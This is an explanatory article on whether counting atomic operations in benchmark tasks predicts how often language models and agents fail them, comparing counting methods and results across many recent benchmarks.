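# Counting atomic operations as a measure of task difficulty in language-model benchmarks

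## What an operation count is and why benchmark builders use it

An operation count is the number of elementary steps that a benchmark's builders assign to a task. A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks, with scoring rules, that researchers use to compare language models or agents, which are language models that can also operate software. Many builders sort their tasks into easy, medium and hard by counting steps. They assume that more models will fail a task with more steps, which is plausible and convenient but wrong for some tasks.

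Suppose a user asks an agent to insert a column chart below the "Quarterly Sales" heading in a Microsoft Word report, add data labels to the chart, and centre the heading. Under the method used for Word edits in *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), this request contains three operations. In that benchmark, inserting a chart and then labelling it counts as two edits, and centring a paragraph counts as one. The chart's type, categories and values don't add to the count because they are settings of a single insertion.

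The request, the input document and the scoring rule together form an item. Each of the three edits is an atomic operation, the smallest step the builders choose to count. An item whose instruction combines two or more atomic operations is a compositional item. If the builders label every item with three or more operations "hard" before they score any model, that label is a difficulty tier.

Empirical difficulty is how often a stated group of models or people fails an item. *DARE* (2026), a study of software-repair tasks, computes it as the number of agents that failed a task divided by the number that attempted it. If six of eight agents fail the chart request, its empirical difficulty is 0.75 for those eight, and a different eight may well produce a different figure. The figure also depends on the scoring rule. Park and colleagues pass an item only if every required check succeeds, including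 checks that the edit left other content alone. An agent that inserts and labels the chart correctly but leaves the heading at the left margin therefore fails the item, as does an agent that returns no document. The operation count is easy to obtain and serves as a proxy for empirical difficulty, which is the quantity that matters.

### Why builders like the count

Builders know the count before any model runs. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a benchmark of web tasks in which each task file lists an expected number of steps. The builders used this estimate, the expected time, and the number of data collections that a correct solution changes to place tasks in five tiers from "easy" to "frontier". The estimate can differ noticeably from the number of steps agents take. Its median for the frontier tier was 45 steps, yet every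 run had a limit of 40 actions, and the limit cut short fewer than 1% of runs. Most agents evidently finished or gave up sooner than the builders had expected.

Measuring empirical difficulty takes more work than counting operations. Park and colleagues tested eight agent systems on 642 items, which means running and scoring 5,136 attempts even if each system tries each item only once. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, call trial and error "a severe computational bottleneck" for longer tasks, and they look for ways to estimate difficulty in advance across 17 agent benchmarks. An operation count is about the easiest estimate to obtain, because builders who assemble an item from a list of edits already have it.

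Benchmark builders can also make tasks harder by raising the operation count. *Complex-Edit* (2025), a benchmark for image editing, starts from a sequence of single edits. Level 1 uses the first edit alone, level 2 merges the first two, and the top level contains the whole sequence. A language model rewrites each merged instruction so that it reads as one request. *WeightBench* (2026), in which agents analyse and alter the internals of neural networks, also has adjustable levels, but they increase the size of the problem instead of adding separate instructions. Each level multiplies a starting quantity by a fixed factor, up to a ceiling. An agent looking for inactive neurons must trace the network's logic through 3 layers at level 1 and 9 at level 2, with a maximum of 24. The levels are meant to keep the benchmark from saturating, which happens when models pass nearly every item and the scores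 no longer separate them.

*Good Benchmarks* (2026) objects to tasks that are "too wide", meaning that they ask for many small deliverables where one large problem would be a better test. Adding operations to an instruction can easily produce such a task.

An operation count also avoids a circular definition of difficulty. If "hard" just means that models fail an item, then saying that models fail hard items tells us nothing. *Good Benchmarks* calls this definition naive and notes that some tasks go from very hard to very easy once someone fixes a bug in them, so a failure rate can reflect a broken task as well as a demanding one. The circularity also occurs in practice. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) compares difficulty labels with pass rates in five collections of terminal tasks, where an agent works by typing commands. One collection's website computes its labels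 from pass rates, so the two would have agreed automatically. The comparison therefore uses the labels in the task files instead.

Psychologists had the same problem earlier. *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees* (Beckmann and Goode, 2017) describes how researchers on complex problem solving treated any task feature that correlated with performance as a contributor to complexity, which left no way to tell complexity from difficulty. An operation count avoids this problem because it can be computed without performance scores. Its predictions of failure rates can therefore be wrong, which makes them worth testing.

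### Three claims behind one label

A label such as "hard" can mean that an item contains more steps, that people find it harder, or that models fail it more often. Builders seldom say which they mean, and each meaning needs different evidence.

A builder can settle the claim about steps by counting, provided that the finished item matches the plan, which it may not. *ComponentBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate menus, panels and other web page components, separates the difficulty its builders intended from the difficulty of the page they built. Tight spacing, clutter or overlapping panels can add difficulty that was not in the design. To measure the built page, the builders replay a recorded human solution and extract 24 structural features, including the size of each target and the number of options around it.

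Data from people are needed to show that they make more errors on tasks with more steps. Education researchers gathered such data long ago, when they fitted pupils' error rates to the number of steps in arithmetic problems. Some recent work on agents relies on human expectation instead. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) calls a task "more complex" if a person planning it in their head would expect more steps, which is a weaker claim than one about human error. Beckmann and Goode attribute complexity to the task and its circumstances, and difficulty to the person attempting it. On their account, a person can find a complex task easy if they have already learned to treat several pieces of information as one.

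*WordEval* found that moving from single-edit to compositional items can lower people's scores much more than a model's. Three people passed 85.2% of the single-edit items on average and 69.4% of the compositional items, a fall of about 16 percentage points. The coding agent Claude Code, running Opus 5, fell only about 3 points, from 87.5% to 84.4%. Qwen Code, running the much weaker Qwen3.8-27B, fell from 50.4% to 31.2%. All eight systems did worse on the compositional items, but the size of the drop varied about sixfold, though I would not rely heavily on the exact figures.

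The benchmark has only 96 compositional items, the three participants' scores fell by between 11 and 24 points, and some Word commands appear more often in one group of items than in the other.

Whether an operation count measures difficulty for language models depends only on how well it predicts their failures. A count can be accurate, and can even predict human effort well, but still predict poorly which items a given model will fail.

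### Acts, cues and dependencies

Breaking a task into countable parts long predates language models. In *Task complexity*, Wood (1986) proposed a general model in which every task has products, required acts and information cues. A product is what the work creates, and an act is a pattern of behaviour with an identifiable purpose. *Cyber-Human System for Remote Collaborators* (2020), in wording taken from Wood, defines information cues as "pieces of information about the attributes of stimulus objects" on which a person can base a judgement.

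Wood derived three dimensions of complexity from these parts. Component complexity depends on how many distinct acts a task requires and how many distinct cues a person must process to perform them. Coordinative complexity concerns how the acts relate, such as when one depends on the result of another. Dynamic complexity arises when the world changes during the task. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) explains that the person then has to monitor the changes and adapt.

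In the Word request, the product is the edited document and the acts are the three edits. The cues include the heading's text, the figures for the chart and the position of the labels. The one dependency is that the agent must create the chart before labeling it. Dynamic complexity is zero as long as nobody else edits the document while the agent is working.

In *Neither Replacement nor Panacea*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) did this kind of analysis in full for three factory-management tasks. They gave the tasks to 134 industrial decision-makers, who used either a dashboard or a chatbot built on a language model. In the simplest task, participants had to find the day in May on which the factory consumed the most. In the next, they had to pick the cutting machine that would benefit most from an automatic power-down feature, and a second choice, based on how long machines sat idle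 and how much energy they drew. In the last, they had to send a maintenance crew, a process crew and a quality crew to three different machines, no two from the same family.

To score component complexity, Figliè and colleagues added up the distinct cues that each act requires. A cue that two acts share can therefore enter the sum twice, which is how the cutting-machine task, with four cues, gets a component score of 7. For coordinative complexity they counted one directed link wherever one act depends on another. They set dynamic complexity to zero, since they had frozen the factory data at a single moment. Following Wood, they gave dependencies double weight:

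total complexity = component score + 2 × number of dependencies

For the crew task, this gives 19 + 2 × 6 = 31. The table lists the scores with the participants' average accuracy (from 0 to 1) and average completion time, both adjusted for the interface they used.

| Task | Acts | Cues | Component score | Dependencies | Total | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day of highest consumption | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.894 | 100 s |
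| Cutting machine for power-down | 2 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 0.846 | 194 s |
| Machines for three crews | 5 | 16 | 19 | 6 | 31 | 0.488 | 359 s |

Even this careful procedure leaves room for judgement. The crew task's prompt lists six indicators for the maintenance crew, six for the process crew and four for the quality crew, for a total of 16. But utilization rate and good cycles each appear in two lists, so someone who counted each distinct indicator once would get 14.

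The accuracy figures partly support the claim about people. As the scores rose, participants did worse, took longer and reported a higher mental workload. Accuracy fell by about 5 points when the number of acts rose from one to two, and by about 36 when it rose from two to five. Because acts, cues and dependencies all increase together across the three tasks, their effects can't be separated. Every participant also took the tasks in the same order, which Figliè and colleagues acknowledge may account for part of the trend.

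An operation count keeps only one column of that table. If each act is one operation, the crew task has a count of 5, which leaves out its 16 cues and 6 dependencies. The count therefore measures part of component complexity and neither of the other two dimensions. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* likewise states that its step count corresponds mainly to component complexity, because the other dimensions are difficult to estimate reliably from benchmark task descriptions. In the Word request, replacing "add data labels to the chart" with "put the date in italics" would leave the count at 3, even though no edit would then depend on another.

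The omission seems to matter, at least for people. Beckmann and Goode analysed how well 294 university students steered simulated systems towards target values by adjusting their inputs. Across four such systems, the largest number of dependencies attached to any single output was a more promising indicator of complexity than the total number of variables or the total number of relationships, neither of which was suitable.

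## How operation counts are turned into difficulty tiers

Benchmark builders turn operation counts into tiers in at least four ways. They merge single operations into longer instructions, write tasks to fit a rule for each tier, count the steps that people took, or set the count directly in a program that generates tasks. A higher tier usually adds other difficulties besides more operations. Depending largely on which method is used, these may include unfamiliar software, more checks to pass or more tempting wrong answers.

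### Merging single edits

*Complex-Edit* starts from an image and a list of 24 atomic edits in nine categories, such as adding an object or changing its colour. OpenAI's GPT-4o uses both to write a sequence of eight instructions, each performing one edit from the list. It then deletes anything beyond the edit itself, such as remarks about its purpose. Finally, it merges the instructions into the cumulative levels described earlier, labelled C1 (one edit) to C8 (all eight).

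The label counts the edits that went into a request, which may be more than a reader would find in the finished text. GPT-4o can reorder or fuse edits when it merges them. In one example, "add a ball of yarn" and "change the color of the yarn to red" become "add a red ball of yarn". This request has a count of two, but most people would probably read it as one edit, and an image model can carry it out as one.

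The builders tested five image-editing models on 531 real and 531 synthetic images, although usage policies restricted Imagen3 to about 60% of the images and SeedEdit to about 95%. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 10 on instruction following (whether the requested changes appear), identity preservation (whether everything else stayed the same), and perceptual quality (whether the picture looks good and has no visible flaws). The table gives the average scores on real images at C1 and C8.

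| Model | Instruction following | Identity preservation | Perceptual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraEdit | 7.13 to 6.56 | 7.76 to 5.93 | 7.45 to 7.29 |
| OmniGen | 6.76 to 6.25 | 8.69 to 6.42 | 7.99 to 7.55 |
| AnyEdit | 5.94 to 1.61 | 8.50 to 8.15 | 6.78 to 7.25 |
| Imagen3 | 7.67 to 7.56 | 8.93 to 6.55 | 7.90 to 7.68 |
| SeedEdit | 9.31 to 8.50 | 9.01 to 6.91 | 8.71 to 8.74 |

Adding seven edits lowered Imagen3's instruction-following score by about a tenth of a point and AnyEdit's by more than four points. AnyEdit also preserved the original content best at C8, probably because it had changed so little of it. The other four models lost around two points of identity preservation, so for them the main harm from longer requests was damage to parts of the picture they hadn't been asked to change.

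*Complex-Edit* also reports a consistent decline in perceptual quality, but on real images these scores changed by less than half a point between C1 and C8, and two of them rose. Perceptual quality is the least trustworthy of the three measures, because people's preferences between pairs of images correlated at 0.23 with GPT-4o's quality scores, compared with 0.47 for instruction following and 0.53 for identity preservation.

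These figures are average scores, not failure rates. An average of 7.56 for instruction following doesn't show how many eight-edit requests Imagen3 completed in full, and the drop from C1 to C8 could be much steeper under all-or-nothing scoring.

The builders also tested GPT-4o as an image editor, but only at C8 and on about 30% of the real images. It scored 9.29 for instruction following, higher than four of the five other models scored with a single edit. A C8 label is therefore of little use for predicting performance unless the model is also known.

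Splitting a C8 request into eight C1 requests, applied one after another, leaves the total number of edits unchanged but usually makes the result worse. Flaws accumulated from one pass to the next, and scores declined steadily on all three measures, even for Imagen3 and SeedEdit. AnyEdit was a partial exception, as it followed instructions better when given the edits one at a time but preserved less of the original.

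### Writing tasks to fit a rule

*DeskCraft* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) defines tiers by how task writers must construct each task. The benchmark has 386 standard tasks, in which an agent operates desktop software such as the 3D program Blender. An L1 task asks for one clearly specified action in the interface. An L2 task combines related L1 tasks and typically involves two to four interdependent operations. An L3 task pursues a larger goal through several interrelated subtasks and comes with several files to work on. Task writers must derive L3 tasks from professional workflows in documentation and tutorials, and may not simply string L1 tasks together.

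The count therefore stops at L2. Wang and colleagues describe their long tasks as requiring more than 50 execution steps, but an execution step is a much smaller unit, such as a click, a keystroke or a scroll. GPT-5.4 averaged 25 such steps and Kimi-K2.6 averaged 31 even on L1 tasks, which supposedly need one action, so an "action" at L1 is closer to one feature of the program than to one click.

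The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the 18 agents completed.

| Agent | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 39.0 | 40.7 | 9.5 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 21.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 22.3 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 19.9 | 10.7 | 1.0 |

The two strongest agents did about as well on tasks with two to four operations as on tasks with one, but the two weaker agents succeeded about half as often. The mix of software may hide part of the effect. Wang and colleagues note that some of the professional programs have more L1 tasks, while common applications have a higher proportion of L2 and L3 tasks. If the professional programs are harder to operate, L1 contains some short but difficult tasks, which would make the increase in difficulty from L1 to L2 look smaller than it is.

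Every agent in the table did far worse at L3, but L3 tasks also have longer instructions and more scoring rules. The median instruction grows from 186 characters at L1 to 501 at L3, and the average number of individual rules in the scoring checks grows from 3.9 to 7.7. Since a task either passes or fails as a whole, more rules mean more ways to fail. The step limit seems to matter much less, at least for Kimi-K2.6. Raising its limit from 100 steps to 300 added less than two percentage points to its success rate.

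Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA*, used looser rules for 466 questions that an AI assistant answers with tools such as a web browser. They acknowledged that "step" and "tool" have no single definition and that most questions can be answered in several ways. As a proxy, they took the number of steps and tools that annotators used when they wrote the questions:

- Level 1 questions generally need no tools, or at most one tool and no more than 5 steps.
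- Level 2 questions generally take roughly 5 to 10 steps and combine different tools.
- Level 3 questions can require any number of steps and tools.

One Level 1 question asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to the US National Institutes of Health website. A Level 3 question starts from a photograph of two astronauts. The assistant must identify the one who appears smaller, find that person's astronaut group, and work out which member spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

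Mialon and colleagues did not treat the cut-offs as strict. A question that took fewer than 10 steps could still go into Level 3 if it required complicated web navigation. This is sensible, but it means the levels already include some human judgement about difficulty. If models fail Level 3 questions more often, the step count is therefore only part of what predicted it.

The systems available in 2023 scored lower at higher levels. GPT-4 with plug-ins, which let it browse the web and run code, answered no more than 30% of Level 1 questions and none at Level 3. People answered 92% of all questions correctly, taking from about 6 minutes for the simplest to 17 for the most complex. Without web access, GPT-4 still answered some questions that the annotators had needed to browse for, mostly because it had memorised the relevant facts. For those questions, the annotators' step count included steps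 the model didn't have to take.

Later papers define the levels more firmly than the original guidelines do, and their definitions conflict. *ReThinker* (2026) gives fewer than 5 steps for Level 1, 5 to 10 for Level 2 and more than 10 for Level 3. *SCOPE* (2025) gives 1 or 2 steps for Level 1 and 3 to 5 for Level 2. A question that takes four steps and one tool is at Level 1 under the original guidelines but at Level 2 in *SCOPE*. The questions kept their original labels, so someone who reads only the description in *SCOPE* will misunderstand what a Level 2 score means.

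Scores have risen a lot since 2023, when GPT-4 with plug-ins answered 15% of all questions correctly. The best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was Claude Opus 4's 64.8% on the 165 public validation questions. The models tested are now more than a year old, so current agents probably score well above this. The published scores combine all three levels, so it is unclear whether the levels still separate easy questions from hard ones. Empirical difficulty also depended on how the evaluators configured a model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.4% normally and 64.2% on its "High" setting, with the same agent software and questions.

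### Counting the steps people took

Watching people do a task avoids relying on an author's estimate of its steps, which can be wrong. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *DigiData* for a benchmark of 309 goals in 37 Android apps. For each goal, they averaged the number of steps, such as tapping, swiping or typing text, that people needed to complete it. They then grouped the goals into ranges by step count, without labelling the ranges easy or hard, and plotted each model's success rate in each range.

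Success tended to fall as the number of steps rose. Sun and colleagues call the analysis preliminary and warn of "the imperfect correlation between step count and task complexity". They used step count because complexity is hard to measure directly.

Their own benchmark shows some of the reasons for the caveat. A person can change a shipping location to the Dominican Republic by typing the name into a search bar, scrolling through a menu or using an alphabetical index. These routes can differ in length, so the average depends partly on which ones the demonstrators chose.

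A demonstration also records what a person did, but not how hard it was to work out what to do. Sun and colleagues separately labelled goals as intuitive or non-intuitive. An average user can search for dog videos on YouTube without help, but might have to look up how to turn off the "stable volume" setting. They point out that non-intuitive goals don't necessarily take more steps. Someone who already knows where the setting is can reach it in a few taps, so a count based on their demonstration will make the goal look easy.

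Familiarity with an app also affects how hard a task is for a model. Sun and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a mixture that included demonstrations from 26 apps. It completed 49.5% of the goals in those apps, but only 20.4% of the goals in apps from categories the demonstrations did not cover. GPT-4o, without this training, completed 26.7% and 26.5% of the same two sets. The two sets were therefore about as hard as each other for GPT-4o, and a step count taken from people cannot account for a gap that appears in one model and not in the other.

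### Setting length and misleading choices separately

Longer tasks usually give a model more chances to pick something that looks right but isn't, so if models fail long tasks more often, the cause could be the length, the misleading choices or both. An operation count measures only length. If misleading choices cause most of the failures, the count will rank tasks correctly only when the number of those choices increases with length.

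Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Bench*, control the two separately in a program that generates planning problems. In one version, an agent receives a timetable with five days and seven time slots per day. Most slots already contain a course, and the agent must fill the remaining *H* slots, choosing from 25 candidates for each, only one of which is correct. Some of the others break a rule for that slot, such as a maximum price, so the agent can rule them out without considering the rest of the timetable. The remaining candidates are decoys, which satisfy the slot's rules but break a rule for the whole timetable, such as a limit on total price.

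The decoy budget *B* is the total number of decoys, which the program distributes over some of the empty slots. With *H* = 5 and *B* = 15, for example, four slots might receive 7, 5, 2 and 1 decoys and the fifth none. The program accepts a decoy only if choosing it breaks a rule for the whole timetable even when the agent fills every later slot correctly. Where possible, it picks decoys that break no such rule while the later slots are still empty, so an agent that chooses one may notice the problem only after filling several more slots.

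To test *H*, Yang and colleagues removed all decoys and increased the number of empty slots from 1 to 21. The number of steps taken by three Qwen3.5 models rose roughly linearly with *H*. This confirms that *H* controls the length of the task, but doesn't by itself establish that longer tasks are harder, because the test measured steps rather than failure rate.

To test *B*, they fixed *H* at 15 and increased the decoy budget from 0 to 25. The same three models' scores fell consistently. All these problems have 15 slots, so a builder who counted each slot as one operation would put them all in the same tier. However, agents may respond to decoys by running more checks and undoing more choices, in which case a larger *B* would also lengthen their runs. The test that measured steps had no decoys, so it can't rule this out.

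The evidence that *H* affects scores comes from a larger experiment with 13 models and 54 combinations of *H* and *B*. The weakest models scored near zero on almost every combination, while the scores of stronger models fell as either setting increased. This fits the idea that length and misleading choices each add difficulty, but results for individual combinations are noisy. Each combination has only six problems, one per subject area, so a single extra failure lowers a model's score by about 17 percentage points.

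The same experiment suggests that the length of an agent's run is an unreliable measure of difficulty. On the same problems, MiniMax M2.1 averaged 454 steps per problem and scored 57.1%, while Qwen3.5-27B averaged 175 steps and scored 74.7%.

### Following a change through the document

*Pixels or Code?* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) bases its tiers on how far a change must spread. Its benchmark contains 1,573 tasks in which a system edits an image of a chart, diagram, web page or similar document. Easy tasks mostly change one label, visual attribute or state. Medium tasks also require linked updates, such as adjusting a bar and a summary after changing a value. Hard tasks change a rule, threshold or structure, which can affect many parts of the image.

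One Hard task is to change the minimum order threshold on a sales dashboard from $50 to $40. Counting only the single edit in the instruction would put this task in the same tier as renaming a label. But the dashboard flags orders below the threshold as at risk, and two orders, worth $43 and $45, are no longer below it. The system must remove their flags and highlighting, reduce the revenue at risk from $126.50 to $38.50, lower the number of at-risk orders from three to one, and correct the displayed rule.

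The builders used a schedule to assign each candidate task a tier and one of 14 operation types before its instruction was written. Each type belongs to a single tier. One language model then wrote an instruction to fit, and another checked whether the task required as much coordination as its tier implied. Five people screened 6,294 candidates and kept 600 Easy, 533 Medium and 440 Hard tasks.

The scoring points show that dependent updates do increase across the tiers, but so do the changes that the instruction requests directly.

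| Average number of scoring points per task | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested changes | 1.15 | 1.87 | 3.34 |
| Dependent updates | 0.01 | 1.66 | 3.46 |
| Content to preserve | 2.58 | 2.99 | 3.72 |

A plain count of requested changes would therefore separate the tiers fairly well on average, though it fails badly for the dashboard task. Because the tiers differ in average count, comparing Easy and Hard scores can't isolate the effect of dependencies. Guo and colleagues compared ten systems tier by tier. Systems that edit the image directly fell in the rankings from Easy to Hard, while systems that write code to redraw the image held stable rankings.

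In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues expanded the instructions for 316 of the tasks to spell out the dependent updates, leaving the target images and scoring unchanged. The image editor GPT-Image-2 then completed 86.8% of the dependent updates, up from 55.1%, and 91.6% of the requested changes, up from 73.3%. DeepSeek-Flash, which writes code, rose from 65.2% to 88.6% on dependent updates. With the image's original source code instead of the expanded instructions, it reached only 69.6%. Much of the difficulty evidently lay in working out what else had to change.

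The expanded instructions explicitly state more operations than the originals, so a builder who counts the operations in the instruction would move the tasks into a higher tier, even though both systems did better on them.

The table compares the procedures. It lists *H* and *B* separately because Yang and colleagues tested them against different outcomes.

| Benchmark | Unit counted | Who or what counts | Cut-offs | Check against error rates |
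|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Complex-Edit* | Single image edit | GPT-4o, as it builds the request | One level per edit, C1 to C8 | Partial: average scores by level, but no failure rates |
| *DeskCraft* | Operation in the interface | Task authors | L1: one; L2: typically 2–4; L3: no number | Yes: little difference between L1 and L2 for the two best agents, large drop at L3 |
| *GAIA* | Step or tool in the annotator's solution | Annotators who wrote the questions | About 5 and 10 steps, with exceptions | Yes, with 2023 systems |
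| *DigiData* | Tap, swipe or other action | Builders, from people's completed attempts | Ranges of steps, with no named tiers | Yes: success tended to fall as steps rose |
| *ACE-Bench*, *H* | Empty slot | Generating program | None; tested from 1 to 21 | Separate test against run length only; scores also fell in the combined experiment |
| *ACE-Bench*, *B* | Decoy | Generating program | None; tested from 0 to 25 | Yes: scores fell with *H* fixed at 15 |
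| *Pixels or Code?* | No fixed unit; how far a change spreads | Schedule, then a model's review | Local change; linked updates; change to a rule or structure | Partial: scores by tier, but requested changes also increase |

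## What counts as one operation

An operation count depends on the unit a benchmark builder chooses and on the rules for applying it. Two careful people can therefore give the same item different counts, and possibly different difficulty tiers.

Suppose an Excel worksheet lists 200 orders in rows 2 to 201, with quantities in column B and unit prices in column C. A user asks an agent to add a column with each order's total and to put the largest totals first. The table gives the number of operations in this request at three levels of detail.

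| Level | Operations | Count |
|---|---|---|
| User intentions | Add the totals; sort the orders | 2 |
| Application commands | Enter a heading; enter a formula; copy it down the column; sort the table | 4 |
| Mouse and keyboard actions | Click D1; type "Total"; press Enter; type "=B2*C2"; press Enter; click D2; double-click its corner to copy the formula down; click D2 again; open the Data tab; click the sort button | 10 |

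If a benchmark builder labels requests with up to 3 operations easy, 4 to 9 medium and 10 or more hard, the request is easy, medium or hard depending on the level at which operations are counted. Even the count of 10 depends on counting the typing of a piece of text as one action. Counting the 11 typed characters separately raises the total to 19.

The number of clicks per intention varies a lot, so a builder who counts clicks can't match one who counts intentions just by setting higher cut-offs. *OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) gives a minimal route for each of 369 desktop tasks and counts the steps in two ways. One count treats every action as a step. The other groups consecutive actions that an agent could carry out from a single view of the screen, such as clicking a cell, typing a formula and filling the column. The table gives the averages for five of the nine applications.

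| Application | Single actions | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| LibreOffice Calc (spreadsheets) | 13.2 | 4.5 |
| LibreOffice Impress (slides) | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| LibreOffice Writer (documents) | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Thunderbird (email) | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Chrome (web) | 5.8 | 4.3 |

Spreadsheet tasks are more than twice as long as web tasks when length is counted in single actions, but almost the same length when it is counted in groups of actions. Writer tasks are longer than Chrome tasks on the first count and shorter on the second, so changing the cut-offs can't make the two counts agree.

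Small disagreements about what counts as one operation also matter when many tasks have similar counts. In *A Taxonomy and Taxonomy-Guided Benchmark Reduction for Spreadsheet Tasks*, Vasilescu, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) estimated how many steps each task implied in SpreadsheetBench, a collection of 912 questions from spreadsheet forums. The most common values were three and four, and few tasks needed seven or more. If the cut-off between two difficulty levels fell between three and four steps, a counting rule that added one step to some tasks could relabel a large part of the benchmark.

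### Merged and cancelled edits

*Complex-Edit* counts its merged request for a red ball of yarn as two edits. *WordEval*'s rule for chart settings would treat the colour as a setting of the yarn and count one edit. Both rules are workable, but a count of two means something different under each.

Some requests are hard to divide into operations even when the wording is fixed. Vasilescu and colleagues found that highlighting the best value in each row fits two of their task types, formatting and comparing values. When a person and a language model labelled such requests differently, neither was clearly right, and the researchers concluded they would need a more detailed coding guide to settle these cases.

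Requests can also include edits that the finished result doesn't need. *What Stays in the Picture?* (Wang, Lin and Zhao, 2026) introduces CRIE-S, a benchmark of 10,000 image-editing requests in which later instructions revise or cancel earlier ones. One request adds a red cat, an old man in a red shirt, a woman in a purple shirt, a yellow flower, a white ball and an orange straw hat. It then changes the woman's clothes to green, makes her crouch, turns the cat blue and removes the flower.

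That is ten edits, but the finished picture needs only five new objects, with ten required properties between them: five colours, four positions and one pose. A benchmark builder could reasonably count 10 operations (the edits), 5 (the objects) or 15 (the objects and their properties).

Cancelled edits still add some difficulty, because a model has to work out which instructions still apply. Wang, Lin and Zhao lengthened requests from 10–12 edits to 16, 24 and 32 without changing the final result, and asked models to state what the picture should contain. A model trained on CRIE-S was right every time at the original length, 92% of the time at 16 edits, and 84% at both 24 and 32. The same model without this training was right between 26% and 41% of the time at the original length and between 14% and 29% at the longer lengths, with no clear decline from 16 edits to 32. Its scores are given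 as ranges because the researchers couldn't judge every answer.

The image editor Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 fully completed none of the 200 original test requests. It completed only 11% when it received just the correct final requirements, so at least for this model, most of the difficulty remained even when it didn't have to work out those requirements itself.

### Loops and alternative routes

Copying a formula down a column of order totals can take one command but fill 200 cells, so a benchmark builder could count it as one operation or 200. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet tasks, reports an average of 593.5 modified cells per task, and 1,164.5 for financial modelling tasks. It presents these figures as evidence of complexity, but they measure the size of the result and may be a poor guide to how many decisions an agent must make. An agent that works out and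 types each of the 200 totals has 200 chances to make a mistake, whereas an agent that copies a formula only has to write it correctly once.

The operation count depends on the agent's method as well as the number of repetitions. Vasilescu and colleagues point out that a user who wants total revenue by region could get it from a pivot table, a SUMIF formula or values entered by hand. An agent that can run code could complete the order request with one script, and therefore one tool call. Similarly, a model can replace a long series of additions with one multiplication.

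Benchmark builders can restrict how a task may be done, but the count then describes only the permitted method. For most applications, Abhyankar and colleagues allowed keyboard shortcuts but excluded scripts unless the task's original source used one, because they considered scripting beyond a typical user. Their counts are therefore sensible for a person at a screen, but could be far too high for an agent that writes code.

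Needing fewer actions doesn't necessarily make a task easier for an agent. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 440 desktop tasks through two interfaces, with the same goals, starting files and checks. Some agents operated the screen with a mouse and keyboard, while others used ready-made application commands, which typically require fewer actions. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 63.9% of the spreadsheet tasks through the screen but only 5.6% through commands. For tasks in the game engine Godot, it passed 73.7% through the screen and 100% through commands.

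Missing commands explain much of the poor performance. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the individual checks. After Zhou and colleagues used the checks to find and repair the gaps, the success rate with commands rose from 48.2% to 69.3% across all tasks. The best agent using the screen reached 59.1%.

Changing the available actions can change both the step count and the failure rate. *SheetMind* (2025) notes that earlier work on spreadsheet agents changed the available actions and the agent's design together, making it hard to tell which affected the results.

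### Steps requested, steps required and steps taken

Benchmark builders can count the operations an instruction requests, the operations in a reference solution (the builders' own way of completing an item), or the steps a model takes. These counts can differ widely for the same item.

The number of operations a user explicitly requests depends on the wording. A user could say "put the biggest orders first" and leave the agent to work out that it needs a column of totals. *Back to the Future* (2026) describes a benchmark that removes objects such as charts and formulas from real workbooks, then generates instructions for restoring them at three levels of detail. Systems that generated code directly did best with detailed instructions, while systems that worked as agents coped better with abstract ones. Spelling out more operations therefore affects systems differently, even when the required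 change to the workbook is the same.

A reference solution avoids this dependence on wording, but it can leave out the steps needed to find the answer. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a program generates a minimal sequence of actions for each web task, such as searching for a product, opening its page and adding it to the cart. The correct product is already specified in the program, so the sequence doesn't include opening other products to find it. An agent may have to open several similar products first, and the benchmark's builders deliberately include some that are easy to confuse with the target.

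An agent's steps include this searching, as well as mistakes and attempts to correct them. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of 305 desktop tasks, agents averaged 55.1 steps per task. Human reviewers judged that 59.8% of steps made progress towards a subgoal. Agents spent an average of 6.2 steps on subgoals they completed and 18.7 on those they made progress on but didn't finish.

*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compares successful and failed runs by three agents on real software bugs. It counts each thought, action and result as a separate step. Earlier research counted all three together as one iteration, which could make the same run look about a third as long. The table gives average steps on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs that people have checked for solvability.

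| Agent | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 54 | 99 |
| SWE-agent | 152 | 180 |
| Prometheus | 147 | 221 |

Each agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones. However, SWE-agent took more steps when it succeeded than OpenHands took when it failed, and it fixed more bugs (333 compared with 265). The agents used different language models, so these figures don't show that taking more steps helped. The difference within each agent doesn't show that longer runs cause failure either, since a stuck agent may keep trying.

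Comparing the steps taken with a reference solution also depends on what counts as a step. Abhyankar and colleagues report that leading agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. Both figures come from the same agent, with 2.7 from counting single actions and 4.3 from counting groups of actions. Each is the agent's success rate divided by an efficiency score that also penalizes steps spent on failed tasks, so neither is a pure ratio of steps.

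### Steps in a model's reasoning

Researchers have also counted steps in the reasoning that models write before they answer. Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, gave six models the same 100 programming tasks and told them to mark each reasoning step with a numbered tag. A step was therefore whatever a model put under one tag. Qwen-QwQ averaged 5.0 steps per task and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 8.2.

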